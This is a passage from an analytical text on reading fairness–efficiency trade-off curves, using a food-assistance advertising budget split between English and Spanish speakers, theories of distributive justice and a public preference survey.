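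On the last graph, raising the Spanish speakers' rate by one percentage point lowers the English speakers' rate by less than one point, because there are fewer Spanish speakers and the same number of applicants changes their rate more. Rates are a reasonable way to compare how well the programme serves each group, but adding the two rates to judge the overall result counts each Spanish speaker more than three times as heavily as each English speaker.

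The vertical scale also affects how large the loss looks. Moving to the 23 per cent target lowers the total by a fifth, but if the axis runs from 20 to 39 applications instead of starting at zero, the curve falls by two-fifths of the graph's height.

When one axis is a fairness score, the choice of score can matter even more. *First-See-Then-Design* plots a bank's expected profit against fairness, using a German dataset on loans. When fairness meant the welfare of the worse-off group, policies with a separate cut-off for each group could keep about 98 per cent of the maximum profit. When it meant equal welfare between the groups, achieving it left the bank with less than 75 per cent. Many policies on the frontier for accuracy and error rates fell below the frontier for profit and welfare.

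### Where the curve stops, and what lies between

The advertising curve runs from an all-English budget to an all-Spanish one. These end points are natural, but they affect how the 23 per cent target looks. On the full curve, the target is a moderate choice well to the left of the middle. If GetCalFresh had ruled out anything beyond parity and ended the curve there, the same target would have been the most extreme point on it.

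Most people will consider only the options that someone has marked. Koenecke and colleagues marked six points for their survey. There are at least two ways to space six points evenly along this frontier:

| Option | Equal steps in budget: Spanish share (total) | Equal steps in share: Spanish share (total) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% (39.0) | 7.7% (39.0) |
| 2 | 14.2% (35.2) | 19.2% (32.8) |
| 3 | 22.3% (31.4) | 30.6% (28.3) |
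| 4 | 32.6% (27.6) | 42.1% (24.8) |
| 5 | 46.2% (23.8) | 53.5% (22.2) |
| 6 | 65.0% (20.0) | 65.0% (20.0) |

With equal steps in budget, three options are below the 23 per cent target and three are above it, whereas only two are below it with equal steps in share. If the people choosing tend to avoid extremes, they would pick a higher Spanish share from the second menu than from the first, although both menus come from the same curve.

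The points on a graph may also be only a sample of the possible options. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* notes that more points could be added to its graph of a bank's lending policies. It suggests that people might settle on points 3 to 5, where the policies are fair, good for both men and women, and still profitable for the bank. Readers can't tell from such a graph whether a better compromise lies between two of the points.

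A graph should also mark current practice. Google's default settings had put GetCalFresh close to the left end of the curve. Without that mark, readers might think that GetCalFresh had already struck some balance between the groups. The mark matters even more when current practice is inside the frontier, as it was for tree inspections in New York. If a graph shows only the frontier, every move along the curve makes something worse, and an agency could use the graph to defend a gap that it could have narrowed without making anything else worse.

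### A larger budget

Every point on the advertising curve costs 400 dollars a day. Suppose GetCalFresh spent 600 dollars a day, with 350 on English advertisements and 250 on Spanish ones. At the same cost per application, it would get about 36 English and 11 Spanish applications. That meets the 23 per cent target without losing any of the English speakers whom the all-English budget reaches. So GetCalFresh could say that parity requires either 8 fewer applicants a day or 200 dollars more, and the second description might well start a different argument, about whether someone should provide the extra money.

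The objection to treating the budget as fixed is fair, but a larger budget doesn't remove the trade-off. With 600 dollars, an all-English plan would bring in 58.5 applications, 12 more than the plan that meets the target. Parity would still reduce the total by a fifth. The extra money would also have to come from somewhere, such as a campaign in another county. An agency can be open about this by drawing two curves, one for its current budget and one for the budget it is requesting.

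*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) draws several curves this way for police officers in Philadelphia. It uses crimes reported in 21 districts between 2006 and 2016, an average of 564 a day, and assumes that each officer sent to a district discovers one crime, if there is one left to discover. An allocation is fair if a crime has a similar chance of discovery in every district. With 50 officers, requiring fairness did not reduce the number of crimes discovered as long as these chances could differ by 10 percentage points. With 400 officers, the same was true even when they could differ by only 4 points.

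Fairness generally reduced total outcomes by a smaller share as the number of officers grew, with exceptions. When the chances could differ by only 3 to 4 points, going from 100 officers to 200 increased the share lost, because officers can't be split between districts. An agency therefore can't assume that equity will reduce its total outcomes by the same share after a budget cut.

### When there is less to share

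A smaller budget also changes how unequal a given rule looks. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare two rules for allocating places. Strict ranking gives everyone in the top category a place before anyone in the next category, while weighting gives each category a fixed proportion of the places.

Suppose 1,000 people need housing, 500 each from groups A and B. The city ranks 200 of them as most urgent, 120 from A and 80 from B, and draws lots within a category when it runs out of places.

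| Places | Chance for A | Chance for B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 62% | 58% | 4 points | 1.07 |
| 200 | 24% | 16% | 8 points | 1.5 |
| 50 | 6% | 4% | 2 points | 1.5 |

Cutting the places from 600 to 50 halves the gap, so the cut would look like progress towards equality on a graph of gaps. A graph of ratios, however, would show B's relative position getting much worse.

Moon and Guha found a similar pattern using October 2024 data on people in the shelters of a large North American city. They assumed the city could house 5 per cent of them, or 468 people, and ranked families above single adults. Refugee claimants would then have a 5.5 per cent chance of a place, and everyone else 4.4 per cent. An official may consider this gap of 1.1 percentage points small, but to someone outside the favoured group it could seem that refugee claimants have a 26 per cent better chance.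 Moon and Guha suggest that the second view is closer to how people experience the rule. This is plausible, but they worked from a model and didn't ask people in the shelters.

They also warn that ratios under strict ranking can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink. Whether they do depends on who is in the top category. In the table, the ratio stops rising at 1.5 once only the most urgent people get places, because 120 of them are from A and 80 from B. If 198 were from A and 2 from B, it would stop at 99. The makeup of the top category sets the limit, so an agency can find the worst case in advance by counting each group's members in that category.

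In the shelter example, weighting the allocation so that families got 70 per cent of the places and single adults 30 per cent reduced refugees' advantage from 26 to 13 per cent. But about 140 of the 468 places then went to single adults, who are less vulnerable than families under this ranking. A graph of the disparity between refugees and others would not show that drawback.

### Prices that depend on a setting

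The advertising curve also treats the cost of each application as fixed, although Spanish applications cost 3.8 times as much as English ones under one of Google's bidding methods and 1.4 times as much under the other. The difference may be partly due to how the two methods work.

Google's *About Maximize conversions bidding* explains that campaigns using this method are designed to spend their full daily budget. If few people search in Spanish, a campaign designed to spend all of its 115 dollars may pay more for each of them. Under Target CPA, the other method, Koenecke and colleagues set the same target cost for both campaigns. This pushed the two costs toward each other, so any difficulty in reaching Spanish speakers would partly lead to fewer applications instead of more expensive ones.

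So the cost gap is partly a design choice, though it's unclear how large a part because the comparison between the two methods is imprecise. No setting can increase the number of people searching in Spanish, but a curve based on one method shouldn't be presented as the cost of reaching Spanish speakers in general. Koenecke and colleagues mention other possible causes inside Google's auction, such as ad quality scores that are less accurate in some languages. If that is the cause, Google could change the frontier without GetCalFresh spending more.

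The curve also covers only search advertisements. GetCalFresh could reach people through radio, text messages or community organisations, and if any of these costs less per Spanish-speaking applicant, the frontier for outreach as a whole is above the one in the study. Legal limits can also change which policies are available. In the German loan data, policies with one cut-off for everybody couldn't come close to eliminating the gap in welfare without a large loss of profit, but policies with a separate cut-off for each group came much closer.

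### People who change after the decision

Most frontiers also hold the population fixed. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines what happens when a bank's decisions change the people who apply next time.

Suppose a bank earns 100 dollars on a loan that is repaid and loses 400 on one that isn't. It breaks even on an applicant with an 80 per cent chance of repaying. An applicant with a 79 per cent chance would cost it 5 dollars on average, so a graph based on past records would show lending to that person as a sacrifice for fairness. But suppose that repaying raises the person's chance to 89 per cent next time, and defaulting lowers it to 69. The bank then earns 45 dollars on average from a second loan if the first was repaid, and refuses a second loan if it wasn't. The second round is worth about 36 dollars on average, compared with nothing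 if the bank had turned the applicant away both times.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that some lending policies that are on the frontier before a bank adopts them can be dominated once each is judged on the population it produces. Policies that give fairness too little weight are dominated by fairer ones if fairness means helping the worse-off group and if lending to that group's members at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the bank than refusing them would. In American credit-score data, policies with small weights on fairness were dominated when the bank's losses came only from loans it had made.

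A graph of accuracy against fairness can show an improvement for the bank that doesn't benefit borrowers. The bank's decisions can become more accurate because people's chances of repaying have fallen so far that the bank can easily predict who will default.

Advertising could have a milder effect of the same kind. Google's software targets people similar to earlier applicants, so a larger Spanish campaign might make later Spanish applications cheaper. The two-week experiments in San Diego were too short to show whether this happens.

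### Does the curve disguise a political choice?

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to the way these graphs frame the argument, though they are mainly concerned with graphs that plot a model's fairness against its accuracy. They compare these to the textbook curve for a company that divides its steel between cars and planes, and doubt that the same method suits fair hiring. In their view, the language of optimisation lends scientific authority to one way of posing the question and suggests that the question has a single best answer.

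They also notice that researchers often write about the "cost of fairness" and rarely about the "cost of accuracy", so only fairness has to be defended. The advertising curve can be read in either direction. Moving from the 23 per cent target back to the all-English budget, which gives the highest total, would add about 8 applications a day and lose 4 from Spanish speakers. Since GetCalFresh now spends roughly in line with the target, starting from the target is arguably the more natural description.

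Cooper and Abrams also argue that drawing a trade-off rules out the possibility that two goals support each other. That seems too strong for frontiers in general, since an agency below its frontier can improve both results, but a graph that omits current practice does hide this possibility. They are also right that the axes leave out harms. Researchers sometimes propose collecting more data about a disadvantaged group to improve both fairness and accuracy, which increases surveillance of people who often already face more of it. In food assistance, extra questions could deter families who fear trouble for relatives without citizenship.

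Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects more broadly to what such analyses hold fixed. His main example is software that predicts which defendants will commit another crime if released before trial. Researchers have compared ways of balancing errors between Black and white defendants, but they usually assume the court must either release or detain each person. Even perfect predictions would lead courts to detain Black defendants more often, because past and present discrimination has exposed them to conditions that raise the risk of crime. Green thinks careful trade-offs within this choice between release and detention can make detention look legitimate and distract from alternatives.

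He proposes two kinds of reform outside the frame, one to reduce the differences between groups before the decision and another to reduce how much depends on it. For college admissions, this would mean better schooling for Black pupils and more ways to live comfortably without a degree. For food assistance, it might mean making every county form as easy to use in Spanish as in English, or enrolling eligible people automatically so that nobody needs to see an advertisement, but neither option appears on GetCalFresh's curve.

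The usual reply is that organisations make the trade-off even when nobody draws it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that people often don't understand how they reach their own decisions, whereas an algorithm can show how much of one goal must be given up to gain a given amount of another. For example, if admitting more minority students would lower a college's average first-year grades, the college can see by how much and has to say what trade-off it will accept. They add that this openness isn't automatic, and want organisations to keep the data and design records for others to examine.

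San Diego is a good example for their side. Google's default settings had produced a Spanish share of about 7 per cent before anyone drew the curve. The study made that choice visible, and GetCalFresh then changed its budget.

The reply is convincing against anyone who would prefer not to draw the curve. It answers Green less well, because people can choose sensibly among the points on a graph without asking why so many forms default to English. The two positions are compatible if an agency shows the curve for its present options, names the reforms that would move it, and adds a second curve where someone can estimate the effects of those reforms. Cooper and Abrams similarly suggest that researchers state their moral assumptions and test whether changing them reverses the conclusion, as they already do with mathematical assumptions. Liu and Garg did something close to this when they rescored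 New York's inspection policies with other weights.

### A checklist for reading a frontier

1. Convert the curve back into numbers of people, and work out the exchange rate at both ends and in the middle.
2. Check where each axis starts. If one shows a total, find out what it adds up.
3. If an axis shows a disparity, find out whether it is a gap or a ratio, and ask for each group's own result.
4. Look for current practice. If it isn't marked, ask the agency to add it.
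5. Ask who chose the end points, how they spaced the options, and which points come from measurements.
6. Ask for the same curve with a larger budget and a smaller one.
7. Find out which prices depend on a setting, a supplier or a law that someone could change.
8. Ask what period the results cover, and whether the policy would change who needs help later.
9. Name one reform that isn't on the graph, and find out who has the power to adopt it.

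## Choosing a point by an ethical rule

GetCalFresh could spend any share of its 400 dollars a day on the Spanish campaign. Call that share *s*. On the straight line that Koenecke and colleagues assume, the budget brings in

*E* = 36 − 29*s* and *S* = 3 + 10*s*

An ethical rule puts a value on each possible result, meaning the numbers of English and Spanish applications a day, so finding the best *s* becomes a calculation. The main theories of distributive justice give very different answers, and several lead to one end of the line or the other.

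### Fixed values pick an end

Suppose each English application is worth *a* and each Spanish one *b*, however many there already are. The total value is then

*a*(36 − 29*s*) + *b*(3 + 10*s*) = 36*a* + 3*b* + (10*b* − 29*a*)*s*

and only the last term depends on *s*. The best budget is therefore all Spanish if a Spanish application counts for more than 2.9 English ones, and all English if it counts for less.

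Koenecke and colleagues make this point in a footnote, because many of the people they surveyed chose a mixed budget. Someone who wants a mixed budget must think either that the true frontier bends outwards or that the value of one more application depends on how well each group is already doing.

### Values that fall as take-up rises

Economists often express the second idea with an isoelastic welfare function. Here it applies to take-up, the number of applications per eligible person. With Spanish speakers as 23 per cent of the eligible population, welfare is

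*W* = 0.77 *u*(*E*/0.77) + 0.23 *u*(*S*/0.23)

where *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*), or ln *x* when *γ* is 1. The number *γ* is called inequality aversion. When it is 0, every application is worth the same. When it is 1, an application from a group with half the take-up is worth twice as much, and when it is 2, four times as much.

With an all-English budget, take-up is 3.6 times as high among English speakers as among Spanish speakers. If *γ* is 1, the first extra Spanish application is therefore worth 3.6 English ones and costs only 2.9, so it makes sense to move some money. Doing so narrows the gap, and it stops being worthwhile when

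(English take-up / Spanish take-up)^*γ* = 2.9

| Inequality aversion *γ* | Budget share *s* | English applications | Spanish applications | Total | English take-up ÷ Spanish take-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 36.0 | 3.0 | 39.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 5% | 34.4 | 3.5 | 38.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 22% | 29.6 | 5.2 | 34.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 33% | 26.3 | 6.3 | 32.6 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 42% | 24.0 | 7.2 | 31.1 | 1.0 |

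For any *γ* below about 0.83, the best budget is still all English. As *γ* grows without limit, the best budget approaches, but never passes, the maximin budget, which raises the worst-off group as far as possible. On this line, that budget also gives demographic parity, because beyond 42 per cent the English speakers become the group with lower take-up.

An aversion of 1 gives equal spending per eligible person. If an English application costs one unit of budget and a Spanish one costs 2.9, every point on the line uses 44.7 units. An aversion of 1 gives 77 per cent of them to English speakers and 23 per cent to Spanish speakers. Raising *γ* therefore moves us from the highest total, through equal spending per eligible person, to equal take-up.

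It is hard to say what *γ* should be, but we can test possible values on a more familiar choice. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, assigns numbers to a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a serious health condition, and must choose between living in the city, which has better treatment for the second child, and living in a suburb, which is a better place for the first to grow up.

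| | First child's well-being | Second child's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 |

Moving to the city leaves the first child 5 units worse off and the second child 1 unit better off. The suburb is the better choice at an aversion of 1, and the city is better by a very small margin at an aversion of 2. The two are equal at about 1.9. So someone who would choose the city, and who was as averse to inequality in take-up, would spend at least a fifth of the advertising budget on the Spanish campaign. This is only a loose check. Parfit warns that such figures suggest more precision than is possible, and they measure how well two children's lives go, which is quite different from how many people in a group apply.

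The benchmark population matters about as much as *γ*, so people who seem to disagree about equality may instead disagree about whom to count. In the earlier example that counted only eligible people who weren't yet enrolled, Spanish speakers made up 33 per cent. With that figure as the benchmark, Spanish speakers' share of the budget rises from 5 to 21 per cent at an aversion of 1, and from 22 to 40 per cent at an aversion of 2.

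### The utilitarian case

Utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. Harsanyi defended this by asking what you would choose if you had an equal chance of being anyone affected. If you were one of about 500,000 poor people in San Diego and didn't know which language you spoke, your chance of applying on a given day would be 39 in 500,000 with an all-English budget and 31 in 500,000 at parity. If you cared only about that chance, the all-English budget would be the better choice.

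Some people accept the thought experiment but reject the conclusion, because someone behind this "veil of ignorance" might care more about avoiding a very bad life than about the chance of a very good one. *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (Adler and Holtug, 2025) shows that a cautious attitude to well-being can turn a related argument of Harsanyi's into an argument for giving extra weight to people who are worse off.

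A utilitarian can also favour Spanish speakers if they gain more from each application. Card and Smith point out that resources usually do more for people who have less, which is a reason to help the worst off. But Spanish speakers would have to gain much more. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the same small benefit adds 2.9 times as much well-being only for someone whose income is 2.9 times lower. Most people eligible for food assistance are poor, so an average income gap that large between the groups seems unlikely.

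The utilitarian's answer seems more likely to change when we account for who would have applied without the advertisements. In the earlier example, most of the English-speaking applicants would have applied anyway but few of the Spanish-speaking ones would have, so a utilitarian would spend the whole budget on the Spanish campaign even without caring about equality.

### Priority for people who are worse off

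Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives a formula for this view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of *g*(*w*), where *w* is one person's lifetime well-being and *g* rises more and more slowly. The extra weight depends on how badly off a person is, not on how they compare with others. Parfit likens this to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

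The isoelastic formula resembles prioritarianism, but it treats a group's take-up as if it were a person's well-being. Applying prioritarianism to individuals gives a different result. Suppose an application raises anyone's well-being by 5 units, and English speakers start at 20 units and Spanish speakers at 5. If *g* is the logarithm, helping an English speaker is worth ln(25/20), or 0.22, and helping a Spanish speaker is worth ln(10/5), or 0.69, which is 3.1 times as much.

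Because these values per person are fixed, the best choice is at one end of the line. The ratio of 3.1 is more than 2.9, so the whole budget should go to the Spanish campaign. If Spanish speakers started at 6 instead of 5, the ratio would be 2.7 and the whole budget should go to the English campaign. On a straight line, a prioritarian therefore has reason to split the budget only if need varies within a group and the first few dollars reach the neediest members.

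Some prioritarians apply *g* to each person's expected well-being, which includes the chance of getting help. This could favour a mixed budget, because a person's chance of applying depends on the group's take-up, but the effect is tiny here. Even over a whole year, the all-English budget would reach only about 3.4 per cent of eligible English speakers, so it would hardly change their average prospects. In the example with starting points of 20 and 5, the weight on a Spanish application would fall only from 4.0 to 3.8 along the whole line, and the best budget would still be all Spanish.

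So a budget share of 22 per cent needs some further reason to care about each group's take-up in itself.

### Equality between the groups

An egalitarian can supply that reason by arguing that it is unfair for Spanish speakers to have much lower take-up than English speakers. Most egalitarians also care about the total, partly because of the levelling-down objection, so they have to decide how much of the total to give up to narrow the gap.

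On the straight advertising line, a penalty proportional to the gap, like the one Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use for court rides, makes either the highest total or exact parity the best choice. With an all-English budget, the gap is 6.7 daily applications per 100,000 eligible people, and it narrows by about 0.85 for each application given up from the total. The best budget is therefore at parity if the penalty for a gap of 1 is more than 1.17 applications, and all English if it is less. Penalising the square of the gap gives budgets between these two points. For example, subtracting 0.2 times the square from the total puts the Spanish share at about 24 per cent.

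The point someone chooses doesn't show which ethical theory they hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. An egalitarian and a prioritarian could therefore agree on every choice for different reasons.

In *Relative Priority*, Buchak defends a view between the two. On this view, the good of people who are relatively worse off counts for more for that reason, but inequality isn't bad in itself. For the two language groups, any extra weight above 2.9 leads to exact parity. It leads no further because, beyond parity, the English speakers would be worse off and their good would get the extra weight.

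With three groups, weighting by rank can make the judgment of a change depend on someone the change doesn't affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the worst-off, middle and best-off person. A change raises Able from 50 to 54 and lowers Baker from 100 to 90, while Rick is unaffected. The weighted total rises if Rick ranks between Able and Baker both before and after the change, but falls if he ranks below both or above both throughout.

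| Rick's level | Score before | Score after | Is the change an improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 390 | 392 | Yes |
| 10 | 230 | 228 | No |

An agency that ranked language groups this way might divide its budget between English and Spanish differently depending on how many Chinese speakers applied, even if neither campaign affected them. Prioritarians count this against such views. Temkin thinks comparisons with unaffected people can matter. He imagines space travellers who could divert an asteroid full of minerals to a planet. He argues that they should make a larger sacrifice to do this if the planet's inhabitants are worse off than everyone else in the universe than if they are better off, even though the inhabitants are equally well off in both cases. Prioritarians can reply that the benefit is worth the same in both cases, and that when the inhabitants are better off than everyone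 else, we merely regret that the asteroid can't go to someone poorer.

Two other rules are easy to confuse with these. Rawls's difference principle is often treated as maximin, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it applies to primary goods, such as income and opportunities, and not to utilities. Rawls's theory doesn't imply that two language groups should apply for food assistance at the same rate. Sufficientists give absolute priority to bringing people up to a threshold. If an agency applied this to take-up, most of the argument would be about where to set the threshold. At 5 daily applications per 100,000 eligible people, for example, the Spanish share of the budget would be 27.5 per cent.

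### Comparing people's claims

A different approach starts from each person's case for being helped. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, begins with two common judgements. Many people would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm, but would let one person die to save a large number from being permanently bedridden.

Voorhoeve's rule is meant to explain both. As *On Limited Aggregation* sets it out, a person's claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are to start with. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The agency then adds up the relevant claims. The philosopher Patrick Tomlin has objected that such views are inconsistent, and Mann defends them in *The relevance view*.

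The rule could matter a great deal to the clinic if a village patient has a fatal illness and the town patients have rashes, because no number of rashes would outweigh the village patient's claim. It matters less for food assistance, where most applicants stand to gain similar benefits. All their claims are relevant, so the agency adds them up, which amounts to maximizing total outcomes.

Voorhoeve and Michael Otsuka also use claims to criticise prioritarians. Suppose a patient will develop either a slight or a severe impairment, with equal probability, and must choose a treatment now. Treating for the severe impairment leads to a well-being of 4 or 7, and treating for the slight one leads to 2 or 10. Treating for the slight impairment has the higher average, 6 against 5.5, so it seems reasonable for the patient to choose it. But if *g* is the square root, a prioritarian who applies it to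 the final outcomes recommends treating for the severe one. Voorhoeve and Otsuka think extra weight for the worse off makes sense only when different people's interests conflict, because one person's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss.

Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, replies that their case has much weaker foundations than it seems. Prioritarians can also restrict their principle to conflicts between people. That would be enough for the advertising budget, where some people gain and others lose.

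Broome's theory says that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. It is the only theory here that can recommend a mixed budget beyond parity. If everyone eligible has an equal claim, take-up should be equal, which puts the Spanish share of the budget at 42 per cent. If Spanish speakers' claims are one and a half times as strong, their take-up should be one and a half times as high, which requires a 57 per cent share and brings in about 19 English and 9 Spanish applications a day. However, *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as saying that fairness is perfectly achieved even if all the candidates get nothing, so fairness alone gives an agency no reason to advertise at all.

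### Groups are not persons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* notes that principles of justice differ on whether the recipients are persons or groups. All the calculations above that led to a mixed budget treat a group's take-up as important. But an average does not make anyone's life better or worse, and people in the same group have very different needs.

Moving from the all-English budget to parity loses about 12 English-speaking applicants a day and gains about 4 Spanish-speaking ones. Suppose 40 per cent of the English speakers and 60 per cent of the Spanish speakers are in deep poverty. The move then loses 4.8 people in deep poverty a day and gains 2.5, and some very poor English speakers miss out so that less needy Spanish speakers can apply. The programme would reach more people in deep poverty only if deep poverty were over 2.9 times as common among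 the Spanish speakers gained as among the English speakers lost.

Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that some English speakers will not see the advertisement and will be less likely to apply. They describe GetCalFresh's goal as assisting "the neediest individuals", but their frontier groups applicants by language and doesn't show how needy they are. An agency that records household income could count the very poor applicants that each campaign brings in.

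One reply is that language is a useful sign of need. An advertiser can't see a searcher's income, but it can see which language they search in. This defence is reasonable as long as the agency tests it and drops it if it is wrong. Another reply is that people benefit when others in their community apply, because they hear about the programme from relatives and neighbours. That would be a benefit to individuals, and the agency could try to measure it.

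The most convincing reply seems to be that individuals can object to unequal chances. With an all-English budget, an eligible Spanish speaker is 3.6 times less likely to apply through GetCalFresh than an eligible English speaker. A Spanish speaker can complain about that without claiming that groups have interests of their own. But many other people, such as English speakers who rarely go online, could make the same complaint. Someone who wants to equalise chances by language in particular needs to explain why language is special, and the explanation is likely to involve how the difference arose.

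### Process and past injustice

So far, each calculation has used only the results. Two counties could have the same frontier for different reasons. In one, Spanish speakers rarely apply because officials used to turn them away unlawfully, while in the other, advertising to them costs more. The isoelastic formula gives the same answer in both, but many people would think the first county owes its Spanish speakers something extra.

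Card and Smith use consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, to criticise common fairness rules, including demographic parity, though they don't claim that the theory is right. These rules cover only the people an agency makes decisions about, the immediate results, and one feature of how those results are distributed. A 23 per cent share of applications could satisfy parity even if most of the Spanish applications failed, or if the lost English applications came from families with more children.

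The isoelastic formula has the same weakness, since it includes only *E* and *S*. A consequentialist would also want to know who received benefits, how their households fared and whether more people applied the following year. On this view, past injustice matters through its effects. If it left Spanish speakers afraid of public offices, outreach may do them more good, and the agency should count that.

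This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't satisfy someone who thinks a county must repair a wrong even when the same money would do equal good elsewhere. That person could use Broome's framework to argue that the wrong gives its victims a stronger claim. But the victims are individuals, and a Spanish speaker who arrived last year may not be one of them.

Concern for process can also count against targeting by language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes egalitarianism as concerned with how people are treated as well as with distribution, and one might think equal treatment forbids an agency from considering language at all. Card and Smith describe rules of this kind as limits on which policies are allowed, whatever their results. The standard criticism is that their defenders struggle to justify the particular limits they choose, and that the limits sometimes lead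 to worse outcomes. It also isn't obvious that any point on the line treats people without regard to language, since an advertisement has to be in some language and the all-English budget buys English search terms.

Card and Smith find serious problems with consequentialism too. Nobody has a reliable way to compare one person's well-being with another's, and any formula that reduces many people's well-being to one number will treat some very different distributions as equal. Critics also say that an impartial planner tends to be paternalistic and to ignore existing power relations. Card and Smith conclude that no way of valuing outcomes is acceptable to everyone, and that choosing one is a political act, so a wide range of people should have a say.

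Chohlas-Wood and colleagues build on their work and suggest starting from people's preferences about results. An agency could show policymakers several possible outcomes and find the penalty for inequality that best fits their choices, instead of choosing a penalty first and accepting whatever it implies. The same method works for *γ*. For example, someone who prefers to spend 30 per cent of the advertising budget on the Spanish campaign has an inequality aversion of about 3.5. They can then check whether they would accept what that number implies for the clinic or for rides to court.

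## Asking people which point they prefer

An agency can infer people's inequality aversion from which point on the frontier they prefer, but someone has to ask them. Koenecke and colleagues showed Americans points on the advertising frontier and asked which they preferred. Most were willing to lose some applications to reach more Spanish speakers. It is harder to say how many they would have given up, because their preferences hardly changed when reaching each additional Spanish speaker meant losing more applications.

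### The advertising survey

The researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 1,532 who passed attention and comprehension checks. They told everyone that Spanish speakers make up 23 per cent of San Diego's poor, then randomly assigned each person to one of five settings.

| Setting | Stated price | Democrats | Republicans |
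|---|---|---|---|
| High | Six English speakers for one Spanish speaker | 161 | 157 |
| Low | Three English speakers for one Spanish speaker | 159 | 149 |
| Equal | One for one | 148 | 153 |
| Reversed low | Three Spanish speakers for one English speaker | 158 | 145 |
| Reversed high | Six Spanish speakers for one English speaker | 140 | 162 |

The high and low settings come from the advertising experiments, although the end points of the high setting imply a trade-off rate of 2.9, not 6. The other three settings are invented.

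Each setting had six options along its frontier, and respondents compared all 15 possible pairs. The option a respondent chose most often counted as their favourite, and ties went to the option with the fewest Spanish speakers. The researchers then reweighted the answers to match the American population by age, education, gender, income, party, race and religion.

| Share preferring the highest total | Democrats, low | Democrats, high | Republicans, low | Republicans, high |
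|---|---|---|---|---|
| As their favourite of the six | 26% | 27% | 46% | 48% |
| When compared only with the option nearest parity | 31% | 37% | 49% | 58% |

The first row shows the main result. Fewer than half of the people in each party, and in every other group the researchers looked at, chose the option with the highest total.

The rule for ties probably makes this result look a little weaker than it is. Someone who answered all 15 questions at random would have the highest total as their favourite 27 per cent of the time, because ties are common and that option wins every tie it is in. The figure for Democrats is about the same. They can't all have been guessing, because the option nearest 23 per cent won more of their comparisons than any other, and guessing would give all six options the same win rate. But some of the apparent support for the highest total may come from people who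 weren't paying much attention.

The second row shows less support for parity. Most Republicans in the high setting wanted to give up something for Spanish speakers, but most also thought that parity gave up too much. If the two parties count equally, parity beats the highest total by 60 to 40 in the low setting but by only 52 to 48 in the high one, a lead small enough to be due to chance. So the survey gives good evidence that most people want some balance between the groups, but much weaker evidence that they want parity when it means giving up more of the total.

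Support for reaching more Spanish speakers was still far higher than support for affirmative action among the same respondents. Affirmative action in the workplace was favoured by 12 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats, while 2 per cent of Republicans and 16 per cent of Democrats thought race should be a major factor in college admissions. Koenecke and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that people may care less about how a non-profit spends its money than about a policy that could affect their own job.

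### Preferring English speakers

Someone could choose the highest total because they want as many people as possible to get help, or because they would rather help English speakers. In the high and low settings, both motives lead to the same option.

The reversed settings separate them, because English speakers cost more to reach and the option with the most English speakers therefore has the lowest total. Anyone who chooses that option accepts fewer applications in order to help fewer Spanish speakers. Republicans were the most likely to choose it, although most did not. In a regression on the three invented settings, being a Republican multiplied the odds of choosing it by about seven.

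Some of the Republican support for the highest total in the main settings therefore probably reflects a preference for English speakers. The survey can't show which respondents had this preference, because each person saw only one setting.

### One Spanish speaker or six English speakers

The researchers also had respondents choose directly between recruiting one Spanish-speaking applicant and recruiting several English-speaking ones (three in the low setting and six in the high). Most Democrats and most Republicans chose the larger number in both settings, which seems to contradict the answers they had just given about budgets.

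Koenecke and colleagues explain that people's choices about one more applicant are a poor predictor of their choices about a whole recruitment strategy. They note that many people chose a mixed budget, although someone who placed a fixed value on each group's applications would have no reason to split the budget on a straight frontier.

The isoelastic formula shows how this could work. With the all-English budget, take-up is 3.6 times as high among English speakers, so someone with an inequality aversion of 2 values one more Spanish application as much as 13 English ones and would give up six English applications to get it. At parity, the same person values the two equally and would refuse to give up even three. The question didn't include how many people from each group had already applied, so anyone who imagined starting from a fair division could choose the six English speakers without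 contradicting themselves.

That makes the explanation possible, but the survey doesn't confirm it. People may also just compare the number of people helped when the numbers are small, or avoid the extreme options when offered a range. A better test would state the starting point, telling half the respondents that 36 English speakers and 3 Spanish speakers had already applied that day, and the other half that the numbers were 24 and 7. If the explanation is right, more people in the first group should choose the Spanish speaker.

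### Did people weigh the price?

Doubling the stated price from three to six made almost no difference to how many people preferred the highest total. In the researchers' regression, the coefficient for the higher price is 0.091 (standard error 0.174), which multiplies the odds of preferring the highest total by about 1.1, compared with 2.4 for being a Republican.

This does not show that people ignored the loss in total outcomes, partly because the estimate is imprecise. If 35 per cent preferred the highest total in the low setting, the true figure in the high setting could be anywhere from about 30 to 45 per cent.

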